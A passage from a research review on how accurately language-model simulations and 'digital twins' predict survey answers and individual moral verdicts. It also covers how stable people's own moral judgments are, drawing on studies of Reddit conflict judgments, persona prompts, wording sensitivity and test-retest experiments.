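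Park and colleagues tested for a partisan lean on the 92 questions where liberals and conservatives differ, and found almost none. Demographic simulations were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, and the most detailed ones were 0.01 too conservative. But a sample can be balanced between left and right and still be too trusting of algorithms. If a care home asked simulated residents about a companion robot, too much trust in algorithms would matter more than a partisan lean.

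### Countries

Most evidence on simulated opinion comes from the United States, where English-language text about public opinion is plentiful. For other countries, naming the country in the prompt makes simulations of overall opinion considerably more accurate, but does little to improve simulations of individuals.

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries on 42 questions. With only gender, age and birth year in the prompt, the simulated country averages had no relation to the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Adding more facts about the respondent, such as education, income, politics and household, brought no consistent improvement. Within countries, the model could hardly tell respondents apart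 with any version of the prompt. It seems to rely on one fixed assumption about each country, regardless of the details given about a resident.

Averaging neighbouring countries' real survey results, without a language model, estimated a country's level more accurately than any version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well. Even a correct ranking leaves it unclear what the model has learned. People in different countries agree fairly well about what a given nationality is like, but Wang cites research showing that these shared impressions differ from how people of that nationality score on the same traits. When a model answers as a German, it may be drawing on data about German attitudes or on Germany's reputation, and agreement with the national average doesn't show which.

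Wang also found that the model ranked countries backwards on some questions. The prompts gave most answer scales only as numbers, such as 1 to 5, and on some questions lower numbers meant more of what was being measured. The model apparently reversed those scales, because stating in words what each end meant corrected the ranking. A researcher who checked only the final averages might have concluded that the model had no information about those countries.

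Wang used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so a larger model may use the extra details better. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash in ten places, including Ghana, Jordan, Moldova, Japan and the United Kingdom. They built on a map of cultures by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places people on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. They sampled respondents to the World Values Survey, turned each one's answers to the questions behind the map into short descriptions, and used these "value personas" to predict the country's answers to other questions.

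In most combinations of model and country, value personas had lower errors than prompts that asked for a typical human's answer, asked for a typical resident's answer, or gave demographic facts. The gains were largest in places such as Ghana that feature little in the models' training text. Adding the person's nationality to a value persona made only a modest difference, presumably because the values already provided most of the same information.

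The value personas still produced too little disagreement. A simple remedy is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more likely, but on a rating scale this also drags the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues add a correction that puts the average back. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for option *k*, whose value on the scale is *r<sub>k</sub>*, the corrected probability is

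$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

where *T* is the temperature and β takes whatever value keeps the average answer unchanged. Suppose the model gives the five options on a scale probabilities of 10%, 80%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%, for an average of 2.03. Raising the temperature to 2 moves the average up to 2.25. With the correction, the average returns to 2.03, but the probabilities are now about 25%, 55%, 13%, 4% and 2%, which is a much more varied public. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions, and the results came much closer to the real spread of answers.

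They caution that accurate totals do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. Their method also needs real survey respondents from the country, so it can extend an existing Ghanaian survey to new questions but cannot replace one. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, found the same limit with American groups. Personas that a model inferred from film reviews, shopping histories or unrelated surveys rarely predicted a group's answers better than a prompt stating one fact, such as "You are Male". Personas drawn from the target survey worked best, especially for small groups.

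*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a method that needs no individual data. It fine-tunes a model on more than 12 million published results for groups, such as the answers of women over 65 in one country, to predict how each group differs from the national result. Among 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, the model got the direction right 84.3% of the time. A simple statistical method scored 76.8%, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, given the same input with a few examples, scored 82.9% and 80.9%.

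The possible gains in accuracy are small. On 278 held-out questions, assuming that every group answered like the nation misplaced about 5.6% of answers, and the fine-tuned model reduced this to 4.5%. On another set of new questions, the two Claude models were more accurate. On surveys published after the underlying model came out, taking the new national figure and adding each group's last known difference from the nation was more accurate than the fine-tuned model, though most of those surveys repeated old questions. The author founded the company that sells the model, and neither its training data nor its weights are public, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The results concern only groups, so a ministry could not use them to learn what a given resident thinks.

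### Topics

Within politics, a simulation's accuracy depends largely on whether answers to the question follow party lines. Ku and colleagues had language models predict how about 600 people in a 2024 Taiwanese election survey answered 14 questions. Each model was given the person's demographics, their answers to 28 other questions, and the overall distribution of answers. The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3% for a conventional statistical model trained on about 960 other respondents. Averaged over three language models, accuracy was 67% on which party would best improve welfare and about 60% on trust in institutions, but 47% on whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good for the country. Ku and colleagues describe the question about a strong leader as one of moral reasoning that party loyalty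 only weakly determines, and the trained statistical model was right only 51% of the time on it.

The models did worst on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. They were right 23% of the time on an 11-point scale, compared with 56% for the statistical model. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes language models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But if the models had hedged by choosing points near the middle, their answers should have bunched together, and two of the three gave answers that varied more than people's did. The statistical model's answers varied less than people's, and its advantage may come from learning that many respondents choose the same point on the scale.

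In the mega-study, twins' answers correlated less with people's answers on political outcomes than on cognitive outcomes, interactions with technology, or social outcomes such as conflict and personality. This need not contradict the Taiwanese results. Ku and colleagues counted matching answers, so a model could score well by knowing what most supporters of a party think. Peng and colleagues used correlations, which measure how well twins rank one person against another.

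Correlations were also lower on questions where one answer was more respectable, and the twins seemed to prefer that answer. This is relevant to moral questions, many of which have an answer people feel they ought to give.

Interviews seem especially useful for simulating people's answers about religion and personal circumstances. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations based on interviews were more accurate than those based on survey histories on questions about religion, class, well-being and work, and simulations that used both were the most accurate in every part of the survey. Personality is also relatively predictable, but economic behavior is not, and training did little to change that. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a slightly lower error on the money games than the prompted ones, but they achieved this by giving nearly every participant the same answer.

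The models that Ma and colleagues tested simulated cultural taste less accurately than most political attitudes. Real respondents liked 24% of the 17 music genres on average, while simulated ones liked between 40% and 46%, depending on the model. About a quarter of real people said they liked gospel, compared with between 76% and 89% of simulated ones. The models also linked the wrong tastes. In the real data, people who liked blues often liked classic rock too, but in the simulated data the two were almost unrelated, while hip-hop and bluegrass were strongly associated. Across all 136 pairs of genres, the strengths of the simulated and real associations had a correlation of only 0.06. The average strength was nearly the same in both, so checking only the average would not have revealed the errors.

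The models in that study date from early 2025 and had only seven demographic facts about each person, which is very little for predicting taste. A party label is often enough to guess a person's politics, but no comparable label exists for liking bluegrass. Moral views may resemble politics or taste in this respect. Opinions on abortion often line up with party and church attendance, but views on whether to report a friend's small theft probably don't. These population results don't measure how well simulations predict an individual's verdict on questions like the theft.

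### Small minorities and other languages

Very little is known about how accurate simulations are for minorities within minorities, such as elderly Muslims in a mostly Christian country who support assisted dying. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members in Park and colleagues' study, too few for a reliable estimate of accuracy. Kumagae and Kaneko excluded groups of fewer than 100 people. Peng and colleagues varied one characteristic at a time, which can show that simulations are less accurate for poorer people, but not that they are especially inaccurate for people who are poor, devout and very conservative.

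One result suggests that accuracy depends on combinations of traits. In a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues, cited by Lam and colleagues, simulations of Singaporeans were more accurate for personas that were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. Neither age nor ethnicity alone would have revealed the low accuracy for the second group. Lee and colleagues' remedy for small groups, using answers from the target survey, requires those groups to have been surveyed already.

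Language is another gap. Park and colleagues conducted their interviews and surveys in English. Wang wrote every prompt in English for all 30 countries, and Lam and colleagues told the model in English which language a respondent spoke at home. Wang cites one test in which the prompt's language did not affect how well a model predicted survey answers. For Ku and colleagues' Mandarin survey in Taiwan, the best model was Qwen, which has strong Chinese capabilities. They attribute its result to its training text, but an OpenAI model without that specialty scored within a point of it.

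None of these studies built a twin from a long interview in a language other than English. A model may learn less from a person's account in Malay or Tamil than from one in English. It might also associate a word for duty or shame with the wrong English idea, which would matter more on a moral question than on one about household income.

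## Predicting individual people's moral verdicts

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate 464 short moral scenarios from very unethical to very ethical. People had rated the same scenarios in earlier studies, and the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings. This result, published in *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?*, encouraged researchers who hoped that models could sometimes replace participants.

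A model can match averages this well without predicting any individual's verdicts. In an invented example, four people and a model rate four acts from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong).

| Act | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lost wallet | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Helping a dying patient to die | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Skipping a sister's wedding | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
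| Eating meat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The model's ratings equal the average for every act, so the correlation is 1. But if we use the model's ratings to predict each person's, all 16 predictions are wrong. The largest errors are on assisted dying, where two people see little or no wrong and two see a serious wrong, but the model predicts a middling view for all of them.

People can disagree widely about social and moral norms. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used 400 rules of thumb about how to behave. A hundred Americans estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, with 50 estimates per rule. Their agreement with one another was −0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Eleven language models given the same task agreed with one another more, but still little, scoring between 0.11 and 0.16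 depending on the prompt. The study compared each model with the most common human answer, so its results don't show how well a model would predict any one participant's answers.

### Predicting one person's survey answers

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested how well language models predict individual people's answers to survey questions about values. They built a dataset, IndieValueCatalog, by converting the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people into plain statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 of the person's statements and then predicted which statement the person would pick on 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of held-out questions and averaged the results.

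The task was scored in a coarse version, which merges answers that point the same way, such as "very secure" and "quite secure", and a fine version, which keeps them separate.

| Predictor | Coarse | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
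| Most common answer | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Majority among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small model fine-tuned on this task | 74.7% | 60.6% |

In the coarse version, the 200 statements raised GPT-4o's score by almost nine points, but the model still did slightly worse than a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer. None of the ten models that Jiang and colleagues prompted beat that baseline, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within half a point. In the fine version, GPT-4o did worse with the 200 statements than with demographics alone, so it may have predicted fairly well which side a person was on but not how strongly they felt.

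The last two rows show that the statements contain much more information than the prompted models used. The similar-people method uses no language model. It finds the people, among some 92,000 other respondents, who share the most answers with the person, and takes a majority vote among them. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on the answers of 1,600 people per question. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the vote, though it had far fewer people to learn from. When the vote was also limited to 1,600 people, it was right only 70.4% of the time. Out of 39 questions, the fine-tuned model got about 29 right, while always choosing the most common answer got about 25 right.

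Both successful methods need other people's answers to the question they are predicting. This makes them useful for filling gaps in a survey, but like Park and colleagues' fine-tuned simulations, they cannot predict answers to a question that nobody has been asked.

The moral questions were among the easier parts of the survey to predict. On ethical values and norms, GPT-4o was right 65.5% of the time with no information about the person and 77.8% of the time with 200 statements about them. Accuracy rose much more on religious values, from 37.2% to 72.8%, and did not rise on economic values. Some of the accuracy on ethics probably reflects consensus, since most people reject theft and a model can guess that someone does without having read anything about them.

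These models date from 2024, and a current model might make better use of the statements. How much it could improve is unknown, because the World Values Survey interviews each respondent only once and so doesn't measure how consistently people repeat their own answers.

### Judges of everyday quarrels

Survey questions are general, but a delegate would often have to judge a particular case. The largest source of individual verdicts on such cases is "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on Reddit. A user describes a conflict, for example over who should pay for a wedding, and asks whether they were in the wrong. Strangers reply with a standard abbreviation for their verdict and usually a few sentences of explanation. Some have judged thousands of conflicts.

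In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) collected 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 of these judges. They trained a small language model to predict a verdict from the post's title and some representation of the judge, usually a numerical summary of that person's other comments. They compared five representations, the simplest being an identification number for each judge.

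The results depended heavily on the data split. When verdicts on the same conflict could appear in both the training and the test data, the five methods were right 84% to 86% of the time. Four of them did about as well on judges who were new to the model. But on new conflicts, accuracy fell to between 66.5% and 69.6%, below the 71% a model would get by answering "not at fault" every time.

The high scores therefore have little to do with the individual judges. If the model has seen how a dozen other people judged the same post, it can predict the thirteenth person's judgment fairly well without knowing who that person is. A personal delegate is useful for new cases, but on those the method did no better than always giving the same answer.

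About seven verdicts in ten are "not at fault", so a model that always predicted that verdict would be right about 70% of the time. Researchers therefore also report macro F1, the average of a model's scores for identifying each of the two verdicts, which is low for a model that never detects blame. On new conflicts, the five methods scored between 52.9 and 56.2 out of 100. Plepi and colleagues put the baseline at 50, so the models had learned only a little about the judges.

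In a second task, the models could also read the judge's comment on the new conflict, with the verdict words removed. Most then identified the verdict at least 83% of the time. These few sentences were much more informative than the judge's record on other cases, which is discouraging for predicting a verdict before the person has considered the case.

Plepi and colleagues also found that predictions were better when the conflict was within a family (F1 of about 65 to 68) than when it involved co-workers or strangers (59 to 62). They conclude that personal information helps more when the people in the conflict are close. But every model in this comparison had some information about the judge, even if only an identification number, so family conflicts may just be easier to predict.

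### Which past comments help

Three years later, in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) studied which of a person's comments are useful to give the model. They used the hard version of the task, with new conflicts and 3.6 million other comments by the same judges.

Without any of a judge's comments, the model predicted 67.0% of verdicts correctly. Including all of the judge's comments lowered accuracy slightly, to 65.9%, and five random comments made almost no difference. The five comments most similar to the new conflict raised accuracy to 71.4% and F1 from 56.0 to 62.6. Adding further comments in order of similarity lowered the scores, probably because each was less relevant than the last. Even the best accuracy is only about a point higher than the model would get by always answering "not at fault",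 but the gain in F1 shows that the model became better at predicting blame.

Henderson and colleagues also sorted comments by whether they disclosed the writer's demographics, experiences, attitudes or relationships. When the model used comments from only one category, demographics gave the highest F1 (58.6), followed by attitudes (57.4), while experiences and relationships each gave about 56. The model did much better with the five similar comments chosen without regard to category.

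The software sorted comments crudely, by looking for phrases such as "I think", which catches real opinions but also remarks like "I think thats a good plan". When the researchers checked 100 comments in each category by hand, 17 of the attitudes and 25 of the experiences were not clean disclosures, so the ranking of the categories is uncertain. It seems safer to conclude that relevance matters more than volume. This fits the shopping study, in which seven well-chosen facts about each person worked better than a full survey history. If the woman who supports assisted dying had once commented on a son who refused to visit his dying father, that comment would probably help more than her age and religion in predicting her verdict on a new family quarrel.

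### A person's trade-offs between values

Two conflicts with different subjects can raise the same moral issue. A quarrel about a wedding and one about a shared flat may both set a person's freedom against what the family expects. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, used this idea in a method called SOLAR. It works in four steps:

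1. A language model lists the pairs of values that conflict in each situation, and identifies which value the judge favoured in each past comment.
2. Because these values are too specific at first ("prioritizing girlfriend's plan to cook together"), the method groups them into 111 broader ones.
3. For a new conflict, the method retrieves the five past comments by the judge whose value trade-offs are most relevant.
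4. GPT-4o reads them and predicts whether the judge would find the poster's behaviour acceptable.

Lee and Goldwasser tested this on the forum's eight most active judges, who had each given between 1,782 and 2,857 verdicts. They compared it with simpler ways of choosing what GPT-4o reads. They also separately scored the disputed conflicts, where the majority verdict had less than 70% support. These made up about 45% of the test cases.

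| What GPT-4o read | F1, all conflicts | F1, disputed conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| A different person's comments | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| The judge's own comments, chosen at random | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The judge's comments on similar conflicts | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The same, with some opposite verdicts included | 77.4 | 57.5 |
| Comments chosen by value trade-offs | 78.1 | 60.6 |

Given a stranger's comments, GPT-4o scored 72.2, presumably by relying on its default standard of acceptable behaviour, which is often close to what most people think. Using the judge's own data instead raised the score by up to six points, but selecting that data by value trade-offs accounted for less than one of them.

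The second column is more relevant to a personal delegate, because a generic answer is often wrong on disputed conflicts. The judge's own data helped somewhat more there, adding eight points. But the elaborate method's best score was only 60.6, barely above the 60.0 from one of the simple classifiers that the researchers trained on each judge's earlier verdicts.

The method produces a readable profile of each person. When boundaries and respect conflicted with social expectations, one judge favored the former 90% of the time and another 45%. Someone could read such a profile and object to it, which is not possible with a bare prediction. But a language model assigned the values, and Lee and Goldwasser left it to future work to ask real people whether such descriptions fit them.

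### Annotators of moral language

Individual differences are easier to learn when the task is narrow and each person has done it thousands of times. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) uses 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators labelled according to moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each foundation, an annotator marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue (such as loyalty), the vice (such as betrayal) or neither. On average, each annotator labelled more than 5,000 tweets.

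The researchers started from BERT, an older language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and trained it to predict the labels. Without information about who labelled each tweet, it had an average F1 of 62.6. They then added a layer that adjusts the prediction for each annotator. A simple version with three numbers per person, one for each label, raised F1 to 66.8. A fuller version with 771 numbers per person reached 72.8. All scores are for tweets that were not in the training data.

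The simple version mostly captures how readily each person applies a label. Ren and colleagues got about equally good results when they replaced its learned numbers with counts of how often each annotator used each label. The fuller version's extra six points probably come from differences in what kinds of tweets people find disloyal or impure. The gains were largest for purity and authority, where the annotators agreed less with one another than they did about care and fairness.

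This is the clearest success in predicting individuals' moral annotations, but it predicts what people see in a text rather than what they think is right. An annotator can recognise an appeal to purity in a tweet and still find the tweet repellent. The 23 annotators also had training in the labelling scheme, and the method cannot represent a new person until that person has labelled some tweets.

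The individual model also did worse than the simple one at predicting each tweet's aggregated label. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging the predictions of all 23 simulated annotators, most of whom had never labelled tweets on the same subject. Dillion and colleagues measured success by agreement with the average, and by that measure the individual model would have seemed worse than the simple one, even though it captures individuals best.

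### How personas change moral answers

Digital twins usually rely on persona prompts instead of thousands of labels. Some research has measured how much such prompts change a model's moral answers, but has not compared those answers with a real person's.

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items rated from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times as each of 100 personas. The researchers then computed two quantities:

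$$R=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma},\qquad S=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30}\tau_q$$

Here σ̄ is the typical spread (standard deviation) of a persona's ratings when it answers the same item repeatedly, and τ<sub>q</sub> is the spread between different personas' average ratings on item *q*. *R*, which they call moral robustness, is high when a persona keeps giving the same answer, and *S*, moral susceptibility, is high when changing the persona changes the answer.

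Susceptibility (*S*) ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04 across models, so switching personas moved a typical answer by between two thirds of a point and one point. Robustness varied much more, from about 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Grok 4 to about 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeated answers had a spread of about 0.3 rating points for the least robust models and less than 0.01 for the most robust.

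Robustness is not a sign that the persona has firm convictions. The researchers ran the models at a low temperature, which makes answers less random, and at a temperature of zero any model would be perfectly robust by this definition. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Because the personas were not portraits of real people, the study can show that a prompt changes the model's answers but not whether the new answers match those of a person who fits the description.

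In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had human judgments for comparison, but only as averages. They had four models judge 131 conflicts from the Reddit forum that had divided people evenly. The models judged as 500 invented personas that combined age, gender, country, class, ideology and personality. The scale ran from 1 (the post's author is to blame) to 5 (the others are), and the human average for these cases was 3.

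Ideology and personality changed the verdicts most, and social class made no reliable difference. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the author the most and libertarian left-wing ones the least, but in three of the four models, every group of personas blamed the author more than people did. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without a persona. Adding a persona changed how much blame the model assigned but did not remove its tendency to side against the author. If a twin keeps this tendency, it will be too harsh on people who ask for judgment, whoever it is supposed to represent.

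### Verdicts that flip with the wording

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured how much models' moral verdicts depend on how a conflict is described. They took 2,939 conflicts posted on the forum in early 2025 and had one model rewrite each in eleven ways that preserved the underlying dispute. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten versions and agreed that all 100 preserved it. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged every version without being assigned a persona, choosing between verdicts such as "author at fault", "others at fault" and "no one at fault".

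Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The models also changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again, so these edits had little effect beyond ordinary inconsistency. Changing the point of view, by retelling the story in the third person or in the first person without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3% of verdicts. Flips were most common in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had originally blamed nobody.

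Adding a single sentence also had consistent effects. Authors received more blame when they reported that other people thought they had overreacted or admitted to having behaved that way before. Authors who insisted they had done nothing wrong often received more blame as well.

The instructions affected the verdicts even more than the story did. The researchers asked for the verdict before or after the explanation, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt. The structured versions agreed with one another only 67.6% of the time. The sample for this figure deliberately included equal numbers of each verdict, so it contains more difficult cases than the forum as a whole, and the figure is not directly comparable with the 24.3%. Galarnyk and colleagues also found large effects of layout. They tested GPT-3.5 on rules taken from the same forum, using a five-step scale. Its answers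 were 1.66 steps from the most common human answer with a plain prompt, and 0.56 steps away with the options and their descriptions in a table.

These are the models' own verdicts, and a detailed persona prompt might make a twin steadier. But a twin equally sensitive to how a story is told would have limited accuracy. Suppose a person would give the same verdict however the story was told, and her twin gives different verdicts on two tellings in 24.3% of cases. In each of those cases, at most one of the twin's two answers can match hers. Averaged over both tellings, the twin can match her at most 75.7% + 12.15%, or about 88% of the time, even if it matches her in every other case. People's own verdicts also shift with wording, so part of this instability could be realistic, but only if the twin's verdicts change on the same cases as the person's.

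A single simulated verdict is weak evidence of what someone would say about a case. Researchers can ask for the verdict several times, varying the instructions and telling the case from each party's point of view, and report how often the answers agree. If the verdict on a doctor's decision is favorable when the patient's daughter tells the story but unfavorable when the nurse does, the simulation does not establish what the person thinks.

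### What kind of judgments these are

Compared with a survey answer, a Reddit verdict has some of the features that Rawls asked for in 1951. The conflict is usually real and ordinary, and the judge is a stranger with nothing to gain. But the judge hears from only one party, doesn't investigate the facts, and may have read other people's verdicts before replying. Like a yes on a questionnaire, the abbreviated verdict also doesn't show how sure the judge was. Most of these data are therefore quick verdicts on short, one-sided texts.

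Another limitation is that none of these datasets has many verdicts on cases from each of a large, varied group of people. The eight judges in Lee and Goldwasser's study and the 23 annotators in Ren and colleagues' study each made thousands of judgments, but they are a tiny and unusual group. People who have judged some 2,000 strangers' quarrels may be more practised, or more set in their ways, than most. The 13,000 judges in Plepi and colleagues' study gave only about 16 verdicts each on average, which gives a model little to learn from. The survey respondents in IndieValueCatalog are far more varied, but they answered general questions rather than judging cases.

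These scores are hard to interpret because none of the studies reports how often a person would repeat their verdict on the same case. Henderson and colleagues reached 71.4% on new conflicts. That leaves little more to predict if forum judges would repeat only 75% of their verdicts, but if they would repeat 95%, it misses most of what is distinctive about the judges.

None of these studies compared people's verdicts on written moral dilemmas with those of twins built from their long interviews or survey histories. The closest evidence in the twin studies comes from single items, such as the vaccine question, on which the twins hardly differed from one another. To test this properly, researchers could ask a few hundred people who already have twins to judge about fifty conflicts, including some disputed ones. They would describe each conflict from both sides, record how sure people were, and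 ask them again two weeks later.

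## How stable people's moral answers are, and how they change with reflection

Psychologists have measured how often people repeat their moral verdicts by giving them the same dilemmas twice, at least a week apart. Many answers change, and further thought seems to explain only a few of the changes.

### The same dilemma a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, with the characters' names changed so the stories would look less familiar.

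About half of the ratings (49%) changed the second time, by two points on average. Many of these changes only made a yes or a no stronger or weaker, and three quarters of the ratings stayed on the same side. But 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, so that someone who had favoured the act now opposed it, or the reverse, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. More than half of the participants (54%) reversed themselves on at least one of the six dilemmas, so the reversals did not come from just a few erratic people.

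An earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer and colleagues, 2017), drew a more reassuring conclusion from similar data: that moral judgments are strongly consistent. In it, 122 adults answered yes or no to five such dilemmas, and again at least eight days later. Participants' average answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66. The correlation for single dilemmas in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data also averaged 0.66, so the two teams differ mostly over how to describe the number. In further experiments by Helzer and colleagues, participants made 32 judgments each, in contexts known to sway such judgments, and their combined scores were almost perfectly consistent.

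A person's general readiness to sacrifice one life for several seems much steadier than their verdict on any single case, because changes in their answers to separate cases average out. This steadiness is more useful to a researcher describing someone's moral outlook than to a delegate, which has to judge one case at a time.

The comparisons so far suggest that people answer sacrificial dilemmas about as consistently as other moral questions, even though the dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires of more general moral items and found similar stability on three measures.

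Within a topic, people's answers are less stable on harder questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people decided which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' details in a new order each time. On these repeated pairs, people departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, least often where nearly everything favoured one patient. If everyone wavered at those rates, two answers to the same question would agree between 68% and 89% of the time, so the ceiling on a simulation's accuracy would vary widely with the question.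 Agreement may be lower among the general public, because the 404 were the minority who persisted out of 1,410 people who began the study.

### Reasons or noise

A changed answer is evidence against a settled view only if nothing prompted the change. Someone who changes her mind about assisted dying after talking to a nurse has done what a reflective person should do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore brought 241 of their participants back for a third round.

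The researchers reasoned that a person who changes her mind for a reason will usually keep the new view. But people who had reversed a rating between the first and second rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. Scores on tests of open-minded thinking and reflectiveness predicted the changes weakly or not at all. About 16% of participants said they had changed their minds through thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for about 19% of the reversals, barely more than their share. Most of the changes look like noise, but people may not notice or remember what changed their minds, so the study cannot rule out a larger role for reasons.

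Over the sessions of the kidney study, some participants took fewer facts about the patients into account. They may have been getting tired, or they may have decided that some facts, such as a patient's drinking, should not count. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system aligned with people's moral preferences should follow changes in their views and ignore the effects of fatigue, but a record of choices alone is not enough to tell the two apart. Their statistical models, trained on people's choices, also made 5% to 16% more errors for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones.

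### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse proposed that survey answers are unstable because many people who answer a question have no opinion on it. His evidence came from interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

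The pattern over time was even more telling. If opinions had drifted gradually, a person's answer in 1958 should have predicted the 1960 answer better than the 1956 one did. Both predicted it about equally well. Converse showed that a simple mixture would produce this result: some people hold a fixed opinion, and everyone else answers at random each time. Let *s* be the share with a fixed opinion. On a two-sided question, the expected agreement between two interviews is

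$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

For 13 in 20 (65%), this gives *s* = 30%. The mixture almost perfectly fitted answers to a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The mixture fitted other questions less well, and he allowed that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds.

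Vague questions could produce the same instability among people who do have opinions. To address this objection, Converse looked at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers to the same questions were much steadier. Later political scientists proposed, more charitably, that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind first. The woman's answer may then depend on whether the previous question reminded her of her father's death or her church's teaching.

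Which of these explanations is true affects what a simulation can represent, but a retest cannot show which it is. Suppose 80% of people repeat their yes or no to some question after two weeks. Perhaps 60% hold a fixed view and the other 40% answer at random, with half of them matching their first answer by chance. Or perhaps everyone leans toward yes or no and gives that answer 89% of the time. A third interview would not distinguish the two populations, because in both about 70% of people would give the same answer all three times. Yet everyone in the second population has a view that a simulation could get right, while 40% of people in the first have none.

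### Defending the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested how firmly people hold moral opinions they have just written down. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 statements on a paper form, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles. The rest rated statements on current issues, for example that large-scale government surveillance of e-mail should be forbidden as a way to fight crime and terrorism.

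The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Turning the page had secretly peeled off a slip of paper with some of the original statements on it, exposing opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the surveillance ought to be forbidden now found the same mark next to a statement that it ought to be permitted.

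Participants noticed fewer than half of the altered answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants. Independent raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. The undetected reversals moved people's stated positions by 4.4 points on average, so not all of these opinions were lukewarm. People noticed more often when they had given an extreme rating, but they still missed 31% of the reversals from one end of the scale to the other. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the changes.

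Hall and colleagues hesitate to conclude that their participants had no real attitudes, because that would mean about half of the Swedish public had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that ordinary moral opinions are much more flexible than a rating makes them look. It also seems possible that many people trust their own handwritten mark over their memory and assume they misread the question the first time. Participants who did object usually said they had misread it.

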